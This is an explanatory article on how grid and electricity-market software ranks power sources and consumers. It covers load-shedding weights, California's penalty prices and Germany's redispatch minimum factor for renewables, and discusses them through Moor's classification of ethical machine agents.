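# Machine ethics in autonomous energy systems: giving grid and market agents moral priorities among power sources and consumers

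## How power systems rank sources and consumers, and what machine ethics adds

Machine ethics in autonomous energy systems concerns the moral priorities of software that runs electricity grids or trades on electricity markets, such as whether it should use wind before coal or keep hospitals supplied before data centres. Power engineers have ranked generators and consumers for about as long as grids have existed, mostly by cost and technical need. Separately, philosophers and computer scientists began in the 2000s to work out how a machine could take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Very little software now running on a grid contains anything its makers would call machine ethics, but a good deal of it contains a ranking set by a legislature, a regulator or an engineer. That ranking affects who gets power and where it comes from, whether or not anybody discussed it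 in moral terms.

Here, an agent is a program that observes part of a power system or market and acts on it without asking a person each time. A priority ranking is any rule that sets which source runs first or which consumer gets power first.

### Three decisions that need a ranking

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning machines that supply the grid slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls. According to the US Department of Energy's *How it Works*, a low enough frequency causes vibrations that can permanently damage equipment, and many generators disconnect to protect themselves. Each disconnection worsens the shortage, and without intervention the cascade can black out the whole grid. More than sixty balancing authorities in the United States work to prevent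 this. In *Grid Reliability and the Role of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, FERC, the federal regulator of interstate transmission and wholesale power, lists hospitals, emergency responders, water treatment and transport among those that depend on a reliable grid.

Power in this section is given in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is a million watts, enough to supply a few hundred to a thousand homes, depending on the country and the time of day. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour.

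Dispatch means deciding how much each generator produces at each moment. The usual rule is the merit order, a list of generators by running cost with the cheapest at the top. Balancing authorities choose a day ahead which units should be ready, then adjust their output in real time as demand departs from the forecast. Fischer, Kalaskar and colleagues (2020), in *Penalty Prices and Scheduling Priorities in CAISO Market*, work through a tiny case for users of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid and its wholesale market. One generator offers 200 MW at $400 per MWh, another offers 100 MW at $600, and demand is 250 MW. The cheaper generator runs flat out, the dearer one supplies the remaining 50 MW, and $600 becomes the price. (The prices are unrealistically high, but the arithmetic is the everyday arithmetic.)

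Sometimes power lines cannot carry the electricity that the cheapest plan would send through them. Curtailment means ordering a generator to produce less than it could, and redispatch means changing the planned output of several generators to relieve an overloaded line. In another of the Californian examples, one generator could supply the entire load, but its line cannot carry that much, so the software cuts the generator to 80 MW. If a dozen generators shared that line, there would have to be some way to choose which ones to cut. Some countries partly settle this choice by law. Germany, for example, uses a "minimum factor" that protects renewable generators.

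Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of consumers to keep the rest of the grid running, is a last resort. As the Department of Energy describes the procedure, American balancing authorities typically begin by alerting market participants and suspending routine maintenance, and they may ask consumers to save power voluntarily. If that is not enough, they call on every available supply, whatever it costs, and then cut off large industrial customers who agreed to this by contract. Only then do they tell each utility how many megawatts to shed, and the utility disconnects circuits, often rotating the outage among districts every few hours. This sequence already has some moral content, because operators set cost aside before disconnecting anyone involuntarily and first cut off customers who have consented.

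From its control room, a utility usually cuts power by the feeder, a local line that serves many consumers. Sparing a hospital therefore also spares the houses on its feeder, and consumers on other feeders bear more of the outages. *When manual load shedding is necessary*, from the Midwest Reliability Organization, which oversees grid reliability in the middle of North America, warns that in extreme events, protecting hospitals and first responders may leave too few other feeders to rotate the outages among.

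Utilities typically leave hospitals connected when they shed load, but the critical-load clause in the American standard for emergency operations does not cover hospitals. A copy of the standard in the 2026 meeting papers of PJM (2026), the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, requires plans to minimise the overlap between circuits marked for shedding and circuits that serve loads essential to the reliability of the bulk power system. A pumping station that feeds gas to a power plant meets this definition, but a hospital does not, because the grid can run without it. Hospitals must therefore be protected in other ways, such as through the utility's own plan or state rules.

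### Programs that operate and programs that trade

Control agents operate equipment. Automatic generation control, for example, adjusts the output of power stations to hold the frequency steady. An under-frequency relay is a much simpler agent that disconnects a feeder, within seconds at most, once the frequency drops below a set value. Many utilities also have control-room software for manual load shedding, which is slower. MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability* describes programs that show the megawatts on each circuit in the load-shedding plan, carry out the switching with confirmation steps, and rotate the circuits after a set time. Such a program is not quite an agent, because a person must confirm its actions. But an operator who must shed load within minutes will mostly confirm what is on a list that someone drew up long before.

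Market agents bid, buy and negotiate. Examples include a company's bidding program and household software that waits for a cheaper or cleaner hour to charge a car. In PJM's market, generators may revise their offers until 65 minutes before the hour, and every five minutes the operator sends them an electronic signal with their target output. The operator's market-clearing software is both a market agent and a grid agent, because it takes in bids and sends instructions to power stations.

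The difference between market agents and control agents matters considerably for ethics. A market agent acts for one owner and affects everyone else through prices. It can refuse to buy coal power, but it cannot keep a hospital's electricity on. A control agent acts on everyone connected to the network it controls, including people who never agreed to this and do not know the agent exists.

### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

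Machine ethics aims to make machines' behaviour towards people morally acceptable and, more ambitiously, to build machines that use moral principles to make choices. Computer ethics, by contrast, deals with how people ought to use computers. The philosopher James Moor introduced the most common classification in machine ethics in 2006 and restated it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Moor included software as well as physical robots, so the classification applies easily to grids.

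Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. A home battery that charges whenever power is cheap also belongs in this class. Its programming ignores coal, but on a windless night its charging may help keep a coal plant running.

Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. Moor gives the example of devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. Similarly, if an engineer removes a hospital's feeder from the list of those a load-shedding program can disconnect, the program will never cut off the hospital, but nothing in it records the reason.

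Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In a power system, such an agent would be a program that represents the harm to patients and the harm to families in unheated homes, and compares them anew in each emergency. Researchers have built prototypes that aim at something like this, including a Bremerhaven simulation in which grid agents negotiate using an ethics score.

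Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human. In a power system, this category includes the human operator but no program.

The border between implicit and explicit agents is the one that matters most for energy systems, and it is less clear than the definitions suggest. Suppose a load-shedding program counts a megawatt of hospital load five times as much as a megawatt of household load. That weight represents a moral priority, and the program uses it to choose which load to cut. Yet the program cannot explain why the weight is five rather than fifty, or detect that the hospital closed last year. Moor requires an explicit agent to have general principles that it adjusts or interprets to fit the situation, and a program with only a fixed weight barely meets that standard.

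Moor also proposed testing such agents by comparing their decisions with people's or by asking for their justifications. Moor thought justifications were more credible evidence, because people disagree so much about the right answer. Asking for justifications favours programs that store their moral considerations in readable form, since the program with the deleted feeder could not explain to a resident why the next street kept its power.

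One of Moor's own examples is close to load shedding. Moor wrote that the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was dangerously incompetent, and that a machine might make better and less biased decisions about whom to help first. But Moor cautioned that people may have good reason to keep a decision for themselves even where a machine would make it competently. Moor also considered computers' lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to machine ethics, though less damaging in a well-defined domain. A grid is well defined on the electrical side, but a program can have precise data on a feeder's load and no data on which of its customers rely on oxygen machines.

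Some philosophers reject this classification. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. Engineers can still use the word "agent", since they mean only a program that acts unattended, but the objection matters for responsibility. If a load-shedding program is not a moral agent, the people who wrote, bought and configured it are entirely responsible for the choice of who loses power, even if the program contains an explicit representation of ethics.

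### Five ways to write a ranking

A programmer must translate "hospitals before homes" into instructions a computer can follow. There are at least five ways to do this, and the choice can change who loses power.

Let S be a plan, for example a set of feeders to switch off, and let x₁(S), x₂(S) and so on be the amounts of each kind of harm that the plan causes, with the most important kind first. A strict order, which philosophers and mathematicians also call lexicographic, compares plans the way a dictionary compares words:

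S ranks above T if xₖ(S) < xₖ(T) at the first k for which xₖ(S) and xₖ(T) differ.

In a strict ranking, no saving on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one, so the top priority can override everything below it. In Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, a robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the law against harming people. Moor points out that if the top law also forbids letting harm happen through inaction, robots might have to roam the world preventing injuries, or block any human plan that carries a risk.

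The second way is to give each harm a weight and add up. The program picks the plan with the smallest total

C(S) = w₁x₁(S) + w₂x₂(S) + … + wₙxₙ(S),

where w₁ is the harm per unit of x₁, and so on. Engineers call the quantity that a program minimises or maximises its objective function. Weights allow trade-offs, so that enough dark homes will eventually outweigh a dark hospital.

A hard constraint, such as never switching off a particular feeder, rules out every plan that violates it. It is simple to write and check, but in a severe enough emergency it may leave no permitted plan, and the program then gives no answer.

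A price or penalty adds a charge for an unwanted action to an ordinary cost calculation. Mathematically, the charge is a weight in units of money. Such charges can look like market prices even though nobody pays them, and grid operators use them often.

A tie-break applies only when the options are otherwise equal. If two generators offer power at the same price, the program chooses the cleaner one. This preference costs nobody anything, so it is easy to agree on, but it seldom changes a decision because exact ties are rare.

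### Three feeders and a hospital

An invented case shows how much the choice of form matters. A utility must shed 4 MW and can only switch off whole feeders. Feeder 1 carries a 1 MW hospital and 3 MW of homes, while feeders 2 and 3 carry 3 MW of homes each. Only feeder 1 carries enough load to meet the target alone, so the serious options are to switch off feeder 1 or to switch off feeders 2 and 3 together. The weighted totals below count each megawatt of homes as 1.

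| Feeders switched off | Load shed | Hospital load lost | Home load lost | Total if hospital weight is 2 | Total if hospital weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 MW | 1 MW | 3 MW | 5 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 MW | 0 MW | 6 MW | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 MW | 1 MW | 6 MW | 8 | 11 |

Under a strict order with hospitals first, the program switches off feeders 2 and 3. This overshoots the target by 2 MW and cuts power to twice as many homes as necessary, but the hospital keeps its power. If the program instead minimizes a weighted sum, the choice depends on the hospital's weight, w. The sum is w + 3 for switching off feeder 1 and 6 for switching off feeders 2 and 3, so the hospital loses power whenever w is below 3. At w = 3 the two plans tie, and the program would need a tie-break rule.

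With a weight of 2, the hospital would still lose power, even though a board that approved that weight could honestly report that its software puts hospitals first. The threshold of 3 comes from the layout of the wires, not from anyone's moral view, and it would be different in a town with different wiring. If the utility could switch consumers off one by one, any weight above 1 would protect the hospital, because the 4 MW could be cut from the 9 MW of homes. Nobody can tell whether a given weight will protect the hospital without looking at the feeders.

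This does not make the strict order better. If feeders 2 and 3 each served 30 MW of homes, the strict order would cut off one feeder, perhaps ten thousand homes or more, to save 1 MW of hospital load. It would do so even if the hospital had a working diesel generator and the homes had no other heat. A weighted sum would do the same only if the hospital's weight were above 27, and someone would at least have had to write down that weight and defend it.

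A hard constraint gives the same result as the strict order as long as shedding 4 MW is enough, but the results differ if the emergency grows to 7 MW. Feeders 2 and 3 together yield only 6 MW, so a program forbidden to switch off feeder 1 has no sufficient plan. The strict order still works. Every sufficient plan now cuts power to the hospital, so the program compares the plans by their effect on homes and switches off feeder 1 together with either feeder 2 or feeder 3. Those two plans are equally bad for the hospital and for homes, so a tie-break is useful here, such as sparing whichever district lost power last time.

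### A ranking in daily use: California's penalty prices

Real electricity markets also set such priorities. In the Californian market, many buyers and sellers submit a self-schedule, which names a quantity but no price. When power or line capacity runs short, the software has to cut some of these schedules but has no prices to rank them by. The operator therefore gives each category a penalty price, which Fischer and colleagues define as an artificial bid price that sets relative priority.

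In one example, two generators can supply 500 MW between them. Local demand is 450 MW, and a trader also wants to export 100 MW. Cutting the export carries a penalty of $1,450 per MWh, and leaving local demand unmet carries one of $1,600. The calculation chooses the lower penalty, serving all the local demand and halving the export. When local demand rises to 550 MW, the export falls to zero and local supply is 50 MW short. The $150 difference between the penalties gives Californian consumers priority, although the program contains no explicit rule to that effect.

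CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026) contains the full list for the day-ahead market. Self-scheduled demand inside California is listed at $1,800 and exports without dedicated supply at $1,050. When power costs are exceptionally high, a second column doubles every number, so the order stays the same. The software treats some items as fixed, such as the part of a generator's schedule below its minimum stable output. Power line limits also have a price. CAISO's *Compliance Filing* (2021) explains that the day-ahead software will rearrange generators to respect a line's limit at any cost up to $5,000 per MWh, and beyond that it relaxes the limit. This ranking comes from contracts and regulation and doesn't claim to be machine ethics, but software uses its numbers to decide between people.

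Penalty prices usually work like a strict order because the operator spaces them out, but they are still weights, so other factors can override the order. Suppose a line is overloaded and the operator can curtail either an ordinary self-scheduled generator, with a penalty of $1,100, or a protected "must-run" generator, with a penalty of $1,350. The ordinary generator should be cut first. But if it is farther from the overloaded line, cutting it by 1 MW might reduce the load on the line by only half a megawatt. Relief from that generator then costs $2,200 per megawatt, against $1,350 from the protected one, and a calculation that only minimizes the total penalty cuts the protected generator. The same problem arose in the hospital example, because of feeders rather than distance.

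Priorities can also get lost between one calculation and the next. Fischer and colleagues explain that the Californian software runs twice, first with the penalty prices to settle the schedules and then with ordinary price limits to produce sensible market prices. Several ranks can end up with the same price in the second run, and under stressed conditions the relative priority from the first run may no longer hold. In September 2020, after the market's performance in August, CAISO made an emergency rule change so that one of its day-ahead processes would use the schedules from the first run.

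Until 2021 the penalty numbers for these priorities appeared only in the operator's business practice manual, as CAISO (2021) noted in a motion to the federal regulator. The regulator had just ordered them into the public tariff, which it must approve. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2022) repeats the reason, which is that the numbers significantly affect the conditions of service. In the same order, FERC rejected a procedure that would have let CAISO change the values temporarily, because it was beyond the scope of the filing. The CAISO tariff of May 2026 does contain such a procedure. A change may last up to ninety days, the operator must notify market participants within one business day and explain it, and no change may alter the order of the priorities. The regulator thus came to treat a software setting as policy, which it could do because someone knew the setting existed.

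### Cost as a ranking

The plain merit order already makes an ethical choice, because in terms of the weighted sum it gives money a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. For example, a coal plant might run at $30 per MWh and emit a tonne of carbon dioxide for each MWh, while a gas plant runs at $40 and emits 0.4 tonnes (invented but plausible figures). If each tonne is counted at p dollars, coal costs 30 + p per MWh and gas costs 40 + 0.4p, so gas runs first once p exceeds about $17. A program with no term for carbon in effect sets p at zero and runs the coal plant first.

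There are respectable reasons to leave it at zero. If a carbon tax already includes the damage in the price of coal, charging for it again in the dispatch software would count it twice. Cheap electricity is itself a moral good, above all for poor households, and an elected legislature is better placed than grid operators to price carbon. These are arguments about what should count and who should decide, and a cost-only ranking has to be justified by such arguments as much as any other ranking does.

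The same goes for load shedding. In the town with three feeders, the instruction "disconnect as few megawatts as possible" gives the hospital a weight of 1, though it sounds purely technical, and the program switches off feeder 1.

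## Germany's rule for curtailing renewables last

When an overloaded line forces German grid operators to curtail generation, the law requires them to spare renewable generators unless the alternatives are much worse, rather than choose by cost alone. Since October 2021, operators have done this by assigning renewable power an artificial price in the software that selects which plants to curtail. Legislators and a regulator set this ranking, and none of them called it machine ethics. The software contains only the price, but the reasons behind it are public in unusual detail and rest on one ratio. As a rule, operators may curtail a megawatt of wind only if that saves them from turning down at least ten megawatts of coal or gas.

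### From European law to one number

Regulation 2019/943, the EU's main law on the electricity market, addresses priority at two stages, the first of which is dispatch. Article 12 makes market-based dispatch the norm and keeps automatic priority mainly for small renewable plants (below 400 kilowatts, or 200 if they started up from 2026), some demonstration projects, and older plants that already had it. A large new wind farm gets no priority under this article but seldom needs it, because it burns no fuel and so comes near the top of the merit order.

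Article 13 covers redispatch, in which low cost does not protect a plant from being turned down, because the cheap plants are already running and filling the lines. Unless the operator buys the reduction through a market, it may turn down renewable plants only if it has no alternative, or if the alternatives would have significantly disproportionate costs or severely endanger the network. Efficient combined heat and power (CHP) plants, which sell both electricity and useful heat, have the same protection, except that the cost of the alternatives need only be disproportionate, not significantly so.

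A 2019 amendment to Germany's Energy Industry Act (*Energiewirtschaftsgesetz*) put the phrase "significantly disproportionate" into numerical terms that a program can use. Under the amended act, operators may curtail renewables only if this generally avoids reducing output from plants without priority by a multiple of that amount. The act calls this multiple the minimum factor (*Mindestfaktor*) and left the federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, to set it between 5 and 15. On 30 November 2020, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020) chose 10 for renewables and 5 for CHP. Both factors took effect on 1 October 2021 with the wider set of rules known as Redispatch 2.0.

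The regulator did not want a strict order, though one would have been simpler to write. Its renewables specialist Jan Sötebier (2019), in *Die Fortentwicklung der Redispatch-Regelungen im EnWG*, told a workshop that priority was welcome so long as it was not "rigidly dogmatic". The minimum factor is therefore a weight, and the German rule deliberately allows for a plant's distance from the line. Under California's penalty prices, by contrast, distance can upset the intended ranking.

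### How the software picks a plant

The operators forecast the flows on their lines and look for overloads. For each plant, they calculate how much the flow on an overloaded line falls when the plant produces one megawatt less. The reduction may be 0.6 megawatts for a plant close to the line and 0.05 for a distant one. The operators must replace whatever they cut on one side of the line with generation on the other. Software then searches for the cheapest combination of cuts and increases that clears all the overloads at once.

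In this search, the operators use actual costs for coal and gas plants and an imputed price for renewables. The imputed price is used only in the calculation and does not affect what the owner of a curtailed plant receives. The operators publish it every year on their page *Calculated prices*, along with the averages it is based on. For the year from October 2025, a megawatt-hour of replacement power cost them €149.37 on average. A conventional plant that produced a megawatt-hour less paid back €40.15, mostly for fuel it had not burned. Moving one megawatt-hour of conventional generation across a line therefore cost €109.22.

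The imputed price P has to make one megawatt-hour of curtailed wind look as expensive as F megawatt-hours of moved conventional generation, where F is the factor. Curtailed wind also needs replacing, so

P + 149.37 = F × 109.22.

With F = 10, the equation gives P = €942.83, and the operators published €942.80. It matches their price for every year since 2021 to within about ten cents.

Now take an invented case. A line is about to carry 6 MW too much for one hour, and the operator can turn down either a wind farm with an effect of 0.6 or a gas plant with an effect of 0.1. It needs 10 MW from the wind farm or 60 MW from the gas plant. The ratio is six to one, below the factor of ten, so the operator cuts the gas. If the gas plant is farther away and has an effect of only 0.05, the operator would need 120 MW from it. That is twelve to one, and the operator cuts the wind. (Real replacement plants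 also affect the line, which this example ignores.)

| Option | Cost in the software | Cost outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 10 MW of wind | €10,922 | €1,494 |
| Cut 60 MW of gas | €6,553 | €6,553 |
| Cut 120 MW of gas | €13,106 | €13,106 |

The last column leaves out the wind farm owner's compensation, because that only moves money from grid customers to the owner. On cost alone, the operator would curtail the wind in both cases. In the first case, the rule keeps 10 MWh of wind power but raises system costs by about €5,060, or roughly €500 per megawatt-hour.

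In the act's wording, the factor holds only "generally", because the imputed price is the same for all plants and is based on averages. If this gas plant had saved no fuel and paid nothing back, moving its output would cost the full €149.37 per megawatt-hour, and the operator would switch to cutting wind at about 73 MW of gas instead of 100. The legislature accepted this imprecision to keep the calculation practical.

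The Bundesnetzagentur made the operators responsible for setting up their algorithms so that the factors generally hold in practice. Some respondents to its consultation wanted outsiders to be able to trace each decision to curtail. The regulator answered that the act gives plant owners no right to check the selection, and that such checks would hardly be possible without revealing trade secrets and perhaps security information. A wind farm's owner can therefore look up the factor but cannot confirm that the operator applied it in a particular case.

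### Why ten

To choose the factors, the regulator simulated a year on the German transmission grid with values across the whole legal range. With both factors at 5, the software already used most of the coal and gas reductions that would help before it cut renewables or CHP, and higher factors added few more. The factors mainly changed the split between renewables and CHP. At 5 and 5, the software cut hardly any CHP and curtailed wind and solar instead. As the renewables factor rose to about 10, the software cut more CHP and less wind and solar, but further increases had little effect. Carbon emissions fell in a similar pattern, while costs rose moderately.

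European law ranks renewables above CHP, so the regulator concluded that the factor for renewables had to be at least 5 higher than the factor for CHP. It set the CHP factor at the legal minimum of 5, which made 10 the lowest permissible value for renewables, and saw little reason to set theirs higher. Total redispatch volume over the year differed by only 7.8% between factors of 5 and 15. But the regulator examined the fifty hours with the most renewable output relative to demand, when redispatch ran at five or six times its average volume. In those hours, a higher factor left operators with fewer effective ways to relieve an overloaded line.

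The renewables federation BEE (2020) objected that the simulations did not adequately reflect the real situation, and one response to the consultation asked for a factor of 15 as a safety margin. The regulator's best argument holds regardless of the simulations. Even if a wind farm has a perfect effect of 1 on a line, a factor of 10 obliges the operator to turn down conventional plants with effects as low as 0.1 first. A stricter priority seems unlikely to be useful, because plants below that level barely help.

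However, the regulator refused to use the factors as climate policy. Raising both would have cut more generation from lignite, the dirtiest form of coal, and lowered emissions slightly. The regulator argued that redispatch exists to keep the grid secure, and that closing coal plants for their emissions is a political decision, which the legislature had already made.

The case for exactly 10 is weaker today than when the regulator made it, because part of the reasoning no longer applies. The main legal ground for choosing 10 over 5 was the need to keep renewables 5 above CHP, which depended on CHP having its own artificial price. A later act abolished that price, so the operators list it only for the first year. The regulator added that it would have picked 10 anyway, since a lower value would mean noticeably more curtailed renewables and higher emissions, but those results also came mostly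 from the trade between renewables and CHP. It also said a lower value would raise costs, although in its own simulations costs rose with the factor.

The factor for renewables still appears to be in force in late 2026. The decision has no expiry date, the imputed price for the year to 30 September 2026 is derived from it, and in May the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) was still refining other parts of Redispatch 2.0.

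### How much Germany curtails, and who pays

Germany spent €3.08 billion on managing overloaded power lines in 2025, according to the federal government's answer to Green members of parliament (Bundesregierung, *Redispatch-Vorbehalt und Netzentwicklungsplan 2025*, 2026). Most of the money went to plants other than curtailed renewables. Conventional plants in the market cost €1.18 billion, and reserve plants cost €1.37 billion, mostly for standing ready. Compensation for the owners of curtailed renewable plants came to €435 million, down from €554 million in 2024. These figures, from the ministry's own table, differ from the economy minister's earlier description of three billion euros' worth of electricity thrown away each year.

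The answer doesn't give the volume of electricity curtailed, but the payments allow a rough estimate. Owners get back the subsidy they lose, which in 2024 averaged €49 per megawatt-hour in winter and €73 in summer. At those rates, €554 million corresponds to roughly 8 to 11 million megawatt-hours, or about 3 to 4% of Germany's annual renewable output. The losses are concentrated in a few places. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) forecasts, based on worst-case grid analyses, that total redispatch costs will reach €4.9 billion by 2029.

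None of these sums is the cost of the preference. The rule lowers compensation for renewables, because operators curtail less of them, and raises payments to coal and gas plants.

### The case for the preference

Wind and sunlight are free and are lost if nobody uses them. When an operator curtails a wind farm, another plant has to fill the gap, usually by burning fuel. When it turns down one gas plant and turns up another, emissions stay about the same. So the two kinds of cut differ morally even if they relieve an overloaded line equally well. German law also sets a target for renewables to supply 80% of electricity consumption in 2030, and to reach it, the country has to make up for every curtailed megawatt-hour elsewhere.

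The argument also concerns investors, because developers build wind farms largely with borrowed money and lenders want to know how much power a project will sell. *Netzanschlusspaket* (2026), by the wind industry association BWE, names three supports that have kept this lending cheap: a strong right to a grid connection, subsidies, and compensation for curtailment. The minimum factor is not among them. With full compensation it would hardly need to be, because an owner who gets paid either way has little reason to care how often the grid operator curtails.

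A bill that the government adopted in July 2026 could change that. As drafted, it would let operators of local distribution grids mark areas where they had curtailed more than 5% of output in the previous year. New renewable plants there would have to give up compensation on up to 20% of their annual production (18% for wind farms in designated wind areas). The government expects this to steer new plants towards places with spare capacity, and estimates that about 5% of substations would have qualified for wind in 2024. BWE warns that grid operators would then have a financial motive to curtail those plants. It also points out that fossil plants in the same areas would keep their connection rights. The factor of ten would matter a good deal to the owner of an unpaid wind farm, because it would help protect the owner's income.

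Experts sharply criticized this clause at a parliamentary hearing in October (Jeglinski, 2026, *Experten üben heftige Kritik am Redispatch-Vorbehalt*). Members of parliament then insisted on changes to the package despite the economy ministry's resistance, and some details were still open on 3 December (Wiedemann, 2026, *Energiepaket*).

### If carbon already has a price

The four companies that run Germany's transmission grid want to abolish the factor. *Variationsrechnung EE-Mindestfaktor* (2025), a simulation study they commissioned from the engineering firm FGH, sets out their case. They argue that the factor counts the harm from carbon dioxide twice, because European power stations must already buy an allowance for every tonne they emit. An allowance cost about €71 in August 2025, and that cost is included in the price of coal and gas power when the software compares plants.

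Economists have a stronger version of this objection. The EU caps the total number of emission allowances, so if German operators leave a wind farm running and burn less gas as a result, a factory or power station elsewhere can use the spare allowances. Total emissions may then not fall at all.

Several considerations justify some preference for renewables on top of the carbon price, though they give no particular reason for a factor of ten. The price of an allowance reflects a political decision about how many to issue, and it may be well below the cost of the damage a tonne of emissions does. It also covers none of the harm from soot or mining. The cap is not completely rigid, because the EU cancels some surplus allowances and sets future caps partly according to how easily emissions have fallen. European legislators also kept the preference in 2019, fourteen years after carbon trading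 began, so they evidently did not think carbon trading made it redundant.

FGH's results are harder to reconcile with the case for the rule. The firm modelled the same year of redispatch with factors of 10, 5 and 3. In a fourth run, it used no factor and priced curtailed renewables only at the subsidy their owners would lose.

| | Factor 10 | Factor 5 | Factor 3 | No factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
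| Cost to the economy | 100 | 85 | 80 | 76 |
| Carbon emissions | 100 | 93 | 90 | 94 |
| Renewables curtailed in Germany | 36 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Renewables curtailed abroad | 64 | 47 | 36 | 29 |

(The last two rows are percentages of all the renewable output curtailed at factor 10.)

Emissions were highest under the rule that protects renewables most, the opposite of what the regulator had found in 2020. FGH attributes this to the factor applying only to German plants. To avoid curtailing German wind, the software curtails foreign renewables, notably Danish ones, and has to curtail more of them because they are farther from the overloaded lines. Without the factor, curtailment in Germany rises by 39% but the total across all countries falls by 21%. Most of the perverse result comes from the software protecting only German renewables, a restriction that the law does not make.

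The companies that commissioned these simulations want the rule abolished, partly because it complicates their work. They argue, for instance, that when the wind is stronger than forecast, the factor can force them to find spare power stations at the last minute. But the mechanism is believable, and not all the results support the companies' conclusion. Emissions were lowest with a factor of 3, not with the factor abolished. FGH argues against 3 because it cuts emissions at €398 a tonne, compared with €71 for an allowance, so the money would do more good elsewhere. That is reasonable if somebody does spend the money elsewhere. Another remedy would be to give foreign wind the same imputed price as German wind.

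The sums are also modest. By FGH's figures, going from a factor of 3 to no factor saves €24.1 million, or about four points on the cost index. At that rate, the full 24 points would be worth very roughly €150 million a year, about a twentieth of what Germany spent on overloaded lines in 2025.

### One price for wind and biogas

The imputed price is the same for everything that German law counts as renewable, including wood-fired power stations and biogas plants. The Bundesnetzagentur noted that it had no authority to set separate factors for subgroups. A uniform price is hard to defend if the preference for renewables is meant to avoid harm. Wood and biogas release carbon dioxide when they burn, and whether regrowing plants offset this depends on the crop, the land and the time allowed. Burning wood also pollutes the air.

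A wind farm that is curtailed for an hour loses that hour's wind for good, but a biogas plant with room in its tank can store the gas and burn it in the evening. Curtailing the biogas plant may therefore waste very little, yet the software applies the same charge of €943 per megawatt-hour.

One argument for keeping all renewables in a single category is that anyone can check whether a plant is legally renewable, whereas ranking plants by actual harm would require an estimate for each fuel, and every industry would lobby over its own. Another is that some biogas plants supply heat that their neighbours depend on. But grid operators already account for each plant's effect on each line, so a second price for fuels that can be stored would add little work, though it would require a change in the law.

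### What a factor of ten says wind is worth

The ten-to-one ratio compares quantities of output that an operator has to move, and is not a judgement that wind power is ten times as good as gas power. Wind would have some advantage even without a rule, because curtailing a wind farm saves no fuel. If operators priced curtailed wind only at its lost subsidy, between €20 and €73 per megawatt-hour, the equation above would give factors of about 1.6 to 2. The legal preference raises the factor to 10.

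At the tipping point, where the choice is between curtailing 10 MW of wind and 100 MW of gas, the rule allows an extra cost of €943 for each megawatt-hour of wind saved. That is about €2,400 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided if the wind replaces a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or €943 if it replaces a coal plant emitting a full tonne. Both figures are on top of the €71 per tonne already included in the fuel costs. They are the maximum under the rule, and most individual decisions cost less. Still, anyone who defends the factor has to justify costs of that size on climate grounds alone or show that other aims, such as steady investment, are worth the difference.

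Nobody chose those figures, and they change from year to year. In the year from October 2024, the gap between what operators paid for replacement power and what they got back was less than half as wide, and the imputed price was €325.80. A year later the price was almost three times as high. The factor was 10 throughout, so fuel and power prices raised the value that the software assigned to a megawatt-hour of wind, without any new decision by the legislature or the regulator.

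## Household software that buys or waits for greener power

Germany's minimum factor applies to everyone on the grid, regardless of their views on wind power. Household software can instead apply one owner's preference for renewables. Some programs buy electricity in a local market and pay more for the sources their owner favours. Others take whatever power the grid supplies but delay charging a phone or a car until that power is cleaner. Both are fairly easy to build, but it is harder to tell whether they do any good, because a household can get credit for clean electricity without changing what any power station does.

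### Turning a preference into a price

In a peer-to-peer electricity market, households and small producers trade directly with each other, usually through programs that negotiate for them. Wholesale markets generally treat all kilowatt-hours as identical. Sorin, Bobo and Pinson (2018), in *Consensus-based Approach to Peer-to-Peer Electricity Markets with Product Differentiation*, worked out how buyers could distinguish between them.

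In their model, each agent minimises its owner's costs, and these include an extra charge on every trade. For a buyer, the charge per kWh is

c = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + …,

where s₁ is the trade's score on some criterion, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh, and v₁ is what the owner would pay to avoid one unit of it. The agent adds c to the asking price and compares the resulting "perceived" prices.

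Suppose an owner sets v at 10 cents per kilogram of carbon dioxide. Gas power costs 21 cents per kWh and emits 0.4 kg, so its perceived price is 25 cents. The agent buys a neighbour's solar power at 24 cents, but buys the gas power if the neighbour asks 26. The preference works like one of California's penalty prices, except that a household sets it for itself.

Other preferences fit the same formula. To favour local supply, the agent scores each trade by distance. To favour poor households, a solar owner's agent might value each kWh sold to them at 3 cents more than they pay, and so accept 15 cents from a poor household over 17 from anyone else. The Oxford engineers Thomas Morstyn and Malcolm McCulloch proposed a related "multi-class" model, which sorts electricity into classes by the attributes of its source and lets each household value the classes differently.

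The agents exchange only quantities and prices, so an owner's values stay private, although Sorin and colleagues leave open whether someone could infer them. They also point out that a regulator, rather than the owner, could set the charge, which would make it a tax. The calculation would be the same either way, so nobody could tell from the code alone whether it applies the owner's moral view or the regulator's.

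A test of the model simulated a year with six producers and six consumers, divided between two sites connected by a single line. Distance was the only criterion. A charge of 1 euro cent per kWh per kilometre cut the energy crossing the line by more than 95%. A smaller charge almost halved it while raising the direct costs of production and consumption by less than 0.01%. Small weights can evidently redirect a lot of trade when the alternatives cost nearly the same.

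But this is weak evidence about green preferences, because the simulation fixed wind and solar output at whatever the weather allowed. A buyer who wanted more solar power could not have caused the panels to produce more.

### Credit for solar power that already exists

The same is true of most real solar panels, which produce as much as they can no matter who buys the power. Suppose the panels on a street produce 10 kWh in an hour and two households use 10 kWh each, so a gas plant supplies the other 10 kWh. With no preferences, each household gets half its power from the panels. If one household's agent buys all the solar power, that household can claim to run entirely on solar, but its neighbour's use of gas power doubles and the plant burns as much gas as before.

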